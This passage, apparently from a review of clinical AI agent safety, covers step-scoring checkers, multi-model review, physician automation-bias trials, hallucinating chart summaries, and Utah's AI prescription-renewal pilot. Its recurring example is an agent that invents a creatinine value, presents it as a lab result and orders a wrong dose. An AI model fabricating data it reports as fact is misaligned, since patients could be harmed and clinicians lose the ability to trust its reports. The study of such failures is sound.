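One of the corrupted chains resembles the rivaroxaban case, where an invented creatinine of 1.4 led to the right dose. Step 5 includes an invented result for a tumour marker blood test, and steps 8 and 9 rely on it, but the chain still reaches the correct diagnosis, a tumour called an immature teratoma. Scoring the steps could catch the invented result, which checking only the answer would miss.

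The table compares the trained scorer with other models on 6,500 new questions. The combined score averages performance on erroneous and correct steps, so it falls if a model marks many correct steps as errors.

| Checker | Erroneous steps found | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer trained for this test | 75.7% | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.5% | 73.7 |
| Med-PRM | 83.8% | 56.1 |
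| QwQ-32B | 85.7% | 39.0 |

Among these five checkers, those that found more errors had lower combined scores because they also rejected more correct steps. QwQ-32B found the most errors but accepted only 15.9% of the correct steps in the corrupted chains. The share of errors a checker finds is therefore of little use without the share of correct steps it rejects.

The trained scorer raised a false alarm in 2.0% of the chains without errors. These chains average about eight steps, so the rate is roughly 0.2% per step. In the earlier calculation, a checker needed a rate of at most about 0.4% per step to interrupt no more than one error-free 27-step run in ten. The scorer would meet that target if it did as well on real agents, but this is a big assumption because its training and test errors came from the same construction process, and it scored short written arguments, not traces containing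 many searches and tool results.

The scorer's detection rate depended heavily on the type of error. It detected 97.5% of the steps with altered numbers, but only 67.2% of those with a false medical fact, 68.8% of those affected by a missing safety check and 53.4% of those affected by a missing earlier step. More suitable training data may help. Adding chains with missing safety checks to the training set raised detection of that error by about 20 percentage points, but also led to slightly more false alarms.

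#### Using the scores to choose an answer

A hospital could also use step scores to choose between several attempts at the same question, by holding a weighted vote in which an attempt counts for more if its steps score well. If two attempts with scores of 0.3 and 0.4 recommend one drug and a third with a score of 0.9 recommends another, the weighted vote favours the second drug, while a plain majority vote would favour the first.

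Zheng, Wang and colleagues tested this with 64 chains per question on two sets of medical exam questions, using three models to write the chains. The weighted vote beat the majority vote in all six combinations of model and question set, but only by 0.24 to 1.10 percentage points. Choosing the single chain with the highest score did worse than the majority vote in five of the six.

Being able to find bad steps evidently does not lead directly to choosing better answers. One reason is that a chain with a false step can still reach the right answer, as in the teratoma case. The scorer also learned from errors that models had planted on purpose, while the 64 chains contained mistakes the models made naturally. For a clinical agent, it may be better to use the scores to stop a run at a false step than to choose among answers.

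### Having a different model review the work

A reviewing model from another developer may miss different errors. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Specialists and other physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much harm taking or omitting them would cause.

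In one study, 31 models made at least one severe error in up to 22.2% of cases. About 77% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test.

Wu and colleagues then arranged models in teams. An "advisor" wrote a plan, and one or two "guardians" revised it with instructions to reduce harm. Each guardian received the inputs and outputs of all earlier models. In the best team, Llama 4 Scout, an open model, wrote the plan. Gemini 2.5 Pro revised it, and LiSA 1.0, which searches a medical knowledge base, made the final revision.

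The five best three-model teams scored 8.0 percentage points higher on safety than the five best single models. This difference may overstate the benefit of using teams, because the study tested well over 100 teams but only 31 single models, and the best five of a larger group tend to score higher.

The safety score also does not show whether the teams made fewer severe errors. It weights the errors in each case by severity and adds them up, and one severe error reduces the case's score to zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the single models, at 69.5%, so it lost about 30 points over the 100 cases. It made no more than about 15 severe errors, which account for at most half of that loss. A team could therefore gain 8 points entirely by avoiding milder errors. Counting each team's cases with a severe error would show whether the teams had fewer of them.

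Wu and colleagues compared three-model teams that ranged from three copies of one model to three models from different companies. The more varied teams tended to score higher on safety. Variety itself may not be the reason, because a varied team is also more likely to contain at least one strong model, which could improve the plan regardless of its blind spots.

A 2026 revision of the study addresses this problem by comparing teams of the same size with the same final reviewer. Scores, which combine completeness and precision weighted by severity, were on average 2.6 points higher when the reviewer checked a different model's plan instead of its own. The choice of final reviewer mattered more than whether it was reviewing its own work, so a hospital might gain more from a better reviewer than from a more varied team.

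### Why reviewers helped in one study and agreed on errors in another

NOHARM reported gains, while MedAgentAudit found false consensus, and its groups of agents often scored below a single copy of a strong model. Several differences between the studies could explain these seemingly conflicting results.

One possible explanation for the different results is the variety of models. All the agents in each MedAgentAudit group ran on the same model, as did the agent and the filter in the OpenManus audit. The matched comparison in NOHARM suggests that variety helps, but the difference of 2.6 points is too small to explain much by itself.

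A reviewer's access to the source probably matters more than which model does the reviewing. In NOHARM, every reviewer could read the original case, and the last member of the best team could also search a medical knowledge base. In MedAgentAudit's pathology case, a false text description of the image spread through the discussion. The best evidence comes from GLEAN, which did much worse with the same model but without the guideline text. Med-HEAL also shows that some models can correct themselves when they have the record. None of these trials varied the reviewer and its access to the source separately, so the two effects are hard to compare directly.

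The tasks also differ in how a second model can help. A NOHARM plan is a list of actions, and most of the severe errors are omissions, so a reviewer can improve the plan by adding a missing test without noticing a mistake in what the first model wrote. The MedAgentAudit groups had to settle on one answer to each question. A second opinion helped only if the group recognised which opinion was right, and groups sometimes followed the majority or the agent with the most relevant job title instead.

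Wu and colleagues scored the final plan, while MedAgentAudit counted faults in the discussion, such as agents repeating their first view. A team could produce a better plan than any of its members working alone and still have many of these faults.

Another problem in studies that use models as judges is that the judges may apply different standards. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites a study by Nasser in which different model judges' scores had almost no agreement (a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.04, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), although each judge was consistent with itself. In the revised NOHARM study, model judges agreed closely with one another and matched human graders about as well as the humans matched each other. This is probably because they compared each plan with actions that physicians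 had already rated, instead of rating the harm themselves.

In the rivaroxaban case, a second copy of the agent's own model could catch the error by fetching the real creatinine result. It might also catch the error from the trace alone, by noticing that the search had returned nothing before the 0.9 appeared. Another company's model could not catch it if it saw only the finished order.

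## Human review and evidence from clinical use

Hospitals usually rely on a clinician to catch errors that the software checks miss. In the rivaroxaban case, a doctor who opened the laboratory results would see the error, but nothing in the finished order would prompt the doctor to look. Several trials have measured how well clinicians catch a model's mistakes, but nearly all tested assistants, which give advice and leave the action to a person. There is much less evidence on agents that act.

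### Physicians given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary references. The researchers gave half of the physicians the original recommendations and inserted errors into three of the six for the other half.

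| Measure | Sound advice | Advice wrong in 3 of 6 cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−8.3 to −19.7) |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−10.0 to −26.6) |

The loss on the three flawed cases was probably larger than the overall 14 points. It would be about 28 points if the score weights all six cases equally and the groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice. Some physicians also never looked at the advice, as NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

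Every physician in the trial had access to ChatGPT, so the results can't show whether wrong advice is worse than none. The errors were also unusually common, at three in six cases, and physicians may be less watchful when errors are rare. The registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants, but the published analysis includes 44. With 22 people in each group, a few missing participants could change the estimate somewhat.

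A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested a warning with 72 physicians, all of whom could consult ChatGPT-5.1. The model's advice again contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. The warning, shown to half of the physicians, consisted of the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light and an accuracy rating derived from three models of different families. Physicians who saw it scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

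The warning helped, but nobody in this trial received error-free advice, so it is unclear how much of the damage the warning undid. The traffic light also relies on other models to check the advice. If all three share the mistake, the physician sees a green light, which could be worse than no light. The trial doesn't show how physicians respond to a green light on wrong advice.

Clinicians also reject good advice, so a hospital can't assume that a human reviewer will only remove errors. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper about a benchmark for second opinions, summarises three randomised trials in which physicians using a model did not clearly outperform the model alone.

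### Citations that make a wrong answer convincing

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied whether showing the evidence behind an AI answer helps a reviewer. They used an assistant called CORA, which searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and links its answers to them. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology answered 16 questions each. For each question, they first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer with its citations, judged whether each citation supported the answer, and gave a final answer.

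Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they reconsidered their answers with CORA. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones. The study had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look at the question.

The results were much less reassuring when CORA was wrong and a citation seemed to support it.

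| Situation | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

On questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when the majority found a supporting citation, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. Physicians therefore had good reason to trust supporting citations, but that trust can also make a wrong answer more convincing when it has one.

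These groups are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign citations at random. A physician already half convinced by an answer may have judged its citation more generously. To test whether the citations themselves change physicians' minds, an experiment could attach relevant but unsupportive passages to a random half of the wrong answers.

The risk grows if an agent's own writing can serve as a source. A later assistant could accurately cite the agent's note from the rivaroxaban case, and a doctor who opened the citation would find the same invented creatinine value the assistant had reported.

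*AI Consilium* describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate. Adding visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

### Fluent text and little time

Polished writing may discourage editing. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) studied a tool at NYU Langone Health that drafts the summary of a patient's stay for the discharge papers, in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model*. The pilot covered 100 general medicine admissions, according to *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* in Becker's Hospital Review. Residents (doctors in training) edited a smaller share of the AI drafts than of the physician-written summaries, yet the attending physicians who reviewed the notes flagged more inaccuracies in the AI drafts.

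The residents may have missed errors because the text read well, or they may have made fewer edits because the drafts needed less work on style. Either way, a low editing rate is poor evidence that a draft is accurate. The senior physicians did find errors, so a second reader was useful, although their count leaves out any errors they also missed.

Two studies of image software for pathologists add some evidence on time pressure and on how often reviewers follow wrong advice. Neither involved a language model. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, then saw the software's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their estimate to the software's side of a 25% threshold. Of these changes, 38 were harmful, replacing a correct judgement with a wrong one, and 29 were helpful. Under time pressure, harmful changes remained at about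 7% of assessments, but the experts' estimates were less accurate.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a far lower figure. In a randomised crossover trial, pathologists adopted harmful wrong advice from the software in only 12 of 5,264 readings, or 0.2%. The rate was low mostly because the software was wrong in only 120 readings. When it was wrong, pathologists adopted its mistake 10% of the time.

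A low overall rate of harmful reliance can therefore hide weak review. To measure how well its clinicians catch errors, a hospital has to look only at the cases in which the software made an error and calculate the share that clinicians caught.

### Assistants inside the record system

As part of their work on medical hallucination, Kim and colleagues surveyed 70 clinicians about their experience with AI tools, and 91.8% reported encountering a medical hallucination. No whole number of people out of 70 rounds to 91.8%, so the percentage probably leaves out respondents who skipped the question. People who had seen such an error were also more likely to answer a survey about it. The result shows that many clinicians who use these tools have encountered hallucinations, but it doesn't measure how often the tools hallucinate or how often clinicians miss the errors.

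A larger dataset comes from Epic IP Insights, a tool in the record system that summarises a hospital patient's chart. An August 2026 preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated it in a seven-hospital system. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) gives the main results. The 12% in the headline is a share of individual statements, not of summaries or uses.

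The researchers collected 706 summaries from 445 hospital stays. They built an agent to detect hallucinations by splitting each summary into small factual statements. They developed it on 30 summaries, compared it with physicians' judgements on five more, and ran it on the remaining 671. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 statements, or about seven of the roughly 60 statements in an average summary.

Physicians did not confirm those flags. The detector agreed with physicians on 96.95% of the 295 statements in the five test summaries, disagreeing on nine. If its error rate was the same elsewhere, the true share of hallucinated statements could be from about 9%, if all its mistakes were false alarms, to about 15%, if they were all misses. Five summaries are too few to estimate the detector's error rate precisely, so the uncertainty is wider than this range. The percentage also gives a slightly wrong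 date the same weight as an invented allergy.

The tool used an average of 5.8% of the patient's available notes, which Yesil Science compares to ignoring more than 94% of the record. The unused notes may have contained little new information, since hospital notes repeat one another heavily, but they could also have included a note that settles a diagnosis, like the telephone note in the adrenal case from PhysicianBench. The hallucination rate doesn't show whether the tool missed anything important, because it measures only what the summary contains.

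A summary also doesn't show how the model produced it. A doctor who reads that a patient has "no history of bleeding" can't tell whether the tool read a note that rules out bleeding or never opened the note that describes it. Only 37.9% of 385 pairs of regenerated summaries had the same meaning, so two doctors could read materially different accounts of one patient.

Of the clinicians surveyed, 97.8% found the tool easy to use, and 45.9% felt comfortable relying on its output with little verification. At an assumed but fairly quick pace of 20 seconds per statement, checking a summary with 60 statements would take 20 minutes, which is longer than many doctors would spend reading the chart themselves. A list of the statements with no matching record entry would make checking more manageable.

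A Stanford pilot of a different tool, MedAgentBrief, had more favourable results. The software used Gemini 2.5 Pro in a multi-step process to draft a summary every night. Eleven hospital physicians received the drafts by email and could choose whether to use them. The tool was an assistant in practice because a physician decided what entered the record, although TechTarget describes the workflow as agentic.

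According to epocrates (2026), the physicians used AI text in 57% of 384 discharges and gave safety feedback on 100 summaries. They reported little potential for harm, and their burnout scores improved. But the safety results depend on the physicians noticing errors. If they missed some for the reasons the NYU study suggests, the summaries containing them would count as safe.

### When the model checks the clinician

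At Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, clinicians saw patients and made the decisions, while a language model checked the record of each visit for mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics and compared clinicians who had this tool with clinicians who did not. In a sample of visits rated by independent physicians, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

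These are relative reductions. Patients' reports of how they felt afterwards did not differ significantly between the groups. That doesn't rule out a benefit, because most people with a cough or a stomach infection recover whatever the clinic does, and a study needs a very large number of patients to detect the few whose outcome changes. The error ratings depended on written records, and the tool prompted clinicians to document more fully, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, helped write the study.

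Penda also had to deal with ignored alerts. At first, clinicians with the tool left serious warnings unresolved in about as many visits as clinicians who never saw them. They did better than the other group only after managers coached the staff and tracked their responses, so the software alone was evidently not enough.

The Penda result is good evidence that a model can usefully check human decisions, but it doesn't show that a clinician can check a model equally well. At Penda, the clinician who had examined the patient judged the problems the model flagged. When an agent does the work and a clinician reviews it, the reviewer may never have met the patient, and knows only what the agent included in its report.

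The number of false alarms would also matter. In the earlier calculation for a 27-step run, only one alarm in three was correct, and CuraView's flags could be correct only about once in eleven at realistic error rates. A clinician could reasonably dismiss most alerts that are wrong this often, but will dismiss some of the true ones too.

### Agents in hospitals

Hospitals now use the word "agent" for a wide range of tools, many of which only write text for staff. HLTH (2026) describes agents at Advocate Health that summarise a patient's history and medicines for pharmacists who verify orders. At ECU Health in North Carolina, an Epic agent prepares summaries for nurses who arrange transfers between hospitals. Other agents at Advocate automate parts of infusion scheduling and patient messaging. This is closer to acting than writing summaries is, although a mistimed appointment is easier to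 correct than a wrong dose.

The pharmacy summary matters because the pharmacist is one of the people who might stop a wrong order. A pharmacist who relies on a summary of another agent's notes is no longer an independent check. Advocate's tool may well draw on the laboratory results directly, but any hospital that adopts such a tool should find out whether theirs does too.

### Utah's prescription renewals

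The clearest case of an agent with authority to act comes from a pilot that Utah began with the company Doctronic in January 2026. Doctronic's AI system questions patients and decides whether to renew their prescriptions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression. The system can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. It may not start new treatments, change existing ones or handle controlled substances.

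According to Healthesystems, in phase one, which covers the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, which covers the next 1,000 patients before phase three begins, physicians still review every decision, but only afterwards. In the terms of Zhu and colleagues, the system therefore counts as a cooperative agent in phase one and comes much closer to full autonomy in phase two.

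TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises Utah's published results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a physician. Multiplying the published percentages gives the share of all cases in each group.

| System's decision | Physician's judgement | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 66% |
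| Renew | Wanted more information, such as a laboratory result | 6% |
| Escalate | Agreed | 19% |
| Escalate | Thought the system was too cautious | 9% |

If those rates continued in phase two and each patient made one request, the system would issue about 720 renewals, and a physician would have wanted more information before about 65 of them. Most of those 65 would probably do no harm, since the patients already take the drugs and the physician might have approved the renewal after seeing the information. But in phase two, the physician would ask for it after the prescription had reached the pharmacy.

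The 91% agreement rate behind these figures is weak evidence that the renewals were correct. Physicians used the information the system had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. If a patient forgot to mention a recent kidney problem and the system never asked about it, the system and the physician could both wrongly approve the renewal. The physicians also knew what the system had recommended, which makes agreement more likely, as in the trials of wrong advice. A stricter test would give physicians the patient's full record and withhold the system's recommendation.

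Whether the system should need that record is disputed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether to make the pilot conditional on access to the patient's existing EHR. It sets out the advantages of access and compares them with the information clinicians normally have when they renew a prescription. The comparison is fair because doctors often renew drugs on limited information too, but without access to the record, no check can compare the agent's inputs with the laboratory entries.

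The state's medical licensing board asked in April for the pilot to be suspended. It argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, which requires someone to check for side effects and new drug interactions, and whether the dose needs to change. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), citing the physician review of every renewal in phase one. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board to urge strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

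Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, published after those results came out, described the pilot as still in phase one. It noted that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own physicians had made the judgements, though the state had begun an independent review. The published results therefore cover only renewals that went through a physician first, so they can't show what happens when the agent acts before a physician's review.

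### The FDA's review criterion

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. A 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from the definition of a device if it meets four criteria. In guidance that it last reissued on 29 January 2026, FDA explains how it interprets them:

1. The software does not analyse medical images or signals, such as an electrocardiogram trace.
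2. It works from medical information, such as laboratory results, discharge summaries and guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendation independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

Failing a criterion doesn't make software illegal, but the FDA may regulate it as a device. The guidance is not binding, so a developer can use another approach that complies with the law.

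For the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that developers identify the software's inputs, describe in plain language how it reaches a recommendation, and summarise the studies that tested it. The output should also show the clinician relevant unknowns, including missing, corrupted or unexpected input values. In the rivaroxaban case, that would mean showing the doctor that the search for creatinine had returned nothing.

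The model can't be relied on to write that warning, because it treats the invented 0.9 as a result and would probably list it among the inputs. A deterministic check could instead build the list of inputs from the trace. For each input, the screen would show the value, its date and the source record entry, or an empty field if no tool call had returned a value. A doctor could then see the problem in seconds without reading 12 steps of reasoning.

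FDA does not consider software for urgent decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for an independent review. The agency says urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated suggestion, and cites a 2004 paper from an aeronautics conference. The pathology results in *Stuck on Suggestions* only partly support this, since time pressure made the errors larger but not more frequent.

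Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists AI among the subjects the guidance does not address. FDA staff briefly discussed language models at a public meeting in March. According to the meeting transcript (FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026), a language model tool may meet the fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables a clinician to review the basis for its recommendations.

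An assistant that drafts the rivaroxaban order could plausibly qualify for lighter regulation. Recommending a single dose would normally fail the third criterion because it is a specific treatment output. But FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The label gives one dose for this patient's kidney function, and the doctor would still review and finalise the order.

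An agent that places the order itself seems to fail both the third and fourth criteria. It doesn't give a professional a recommendation to consider, and no one can review the basis of its decision before it takes effect. Reviewing the trace the next day helps find patterns of error, but it comes too late to be an independent judgement on that order. By this reading, an agent with write access needs either a clinician's approval before each clinical action or regulation as a device.

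For assistants, the criterion also has a gap because it covers whether clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation, but not how often they catch an error when they do. FDA notes that some developers may need usability tests but doesn't specifically recommend what those tests should show. CORA displayed its sources, and its physicians still gave up 15 of 23 correct answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. A more informative test would insert known errors into a sample of recommendations and measure how many of them clinicians find, as the trials in Pakistan did.

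### Why few reports of harm would be weak evidence

None of these results includes a confirmed patient injury caused by an autonomous clinical agent. This is weak evidence of safety, partly because so few agents have been in a position to cause one. In the Utah results, a physician reviewed every renewal before it went through. Most other hospital tools write text that a person then uses, so a human decision would come between the tool's output and any injury.

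Pilots are also small, so they can miss rare injuries. If none of the 250 patients in a pilot is injured, the true injury rate could still be as high as about 1.2% (3 ÷ 250, a standard approximation for the upper 95% confidence limit). If none of the next 1,000 patients is injured either, the limit falls to about 0.24%, or roughly one patient in 400. Both figures assume that someone follows up every patient and recognises every injury.

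In practice, many injuries would go unrecognised. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy (2026) points out that patients and families are often the first to notice harm, but that AI tools in health systems are largely invisible to them. A patient who doesn't know that software prepared a prescription has no reason to mention the software in a complaint.

Many of the injuries would also look like ordinary complications of treatment. Bleeding is a known risk of rivaroxaban even at the right dose. If the 80-year-old man bled after taking 20 mg a day, his doctors could reasonably record the bleeding as a side effect of the drug. To link it to the agent, someone would have to notice that the dose was too high for his kidney function, retrieve the trace, and find that the creatinine value at step 6 had no matching laboratory entry.
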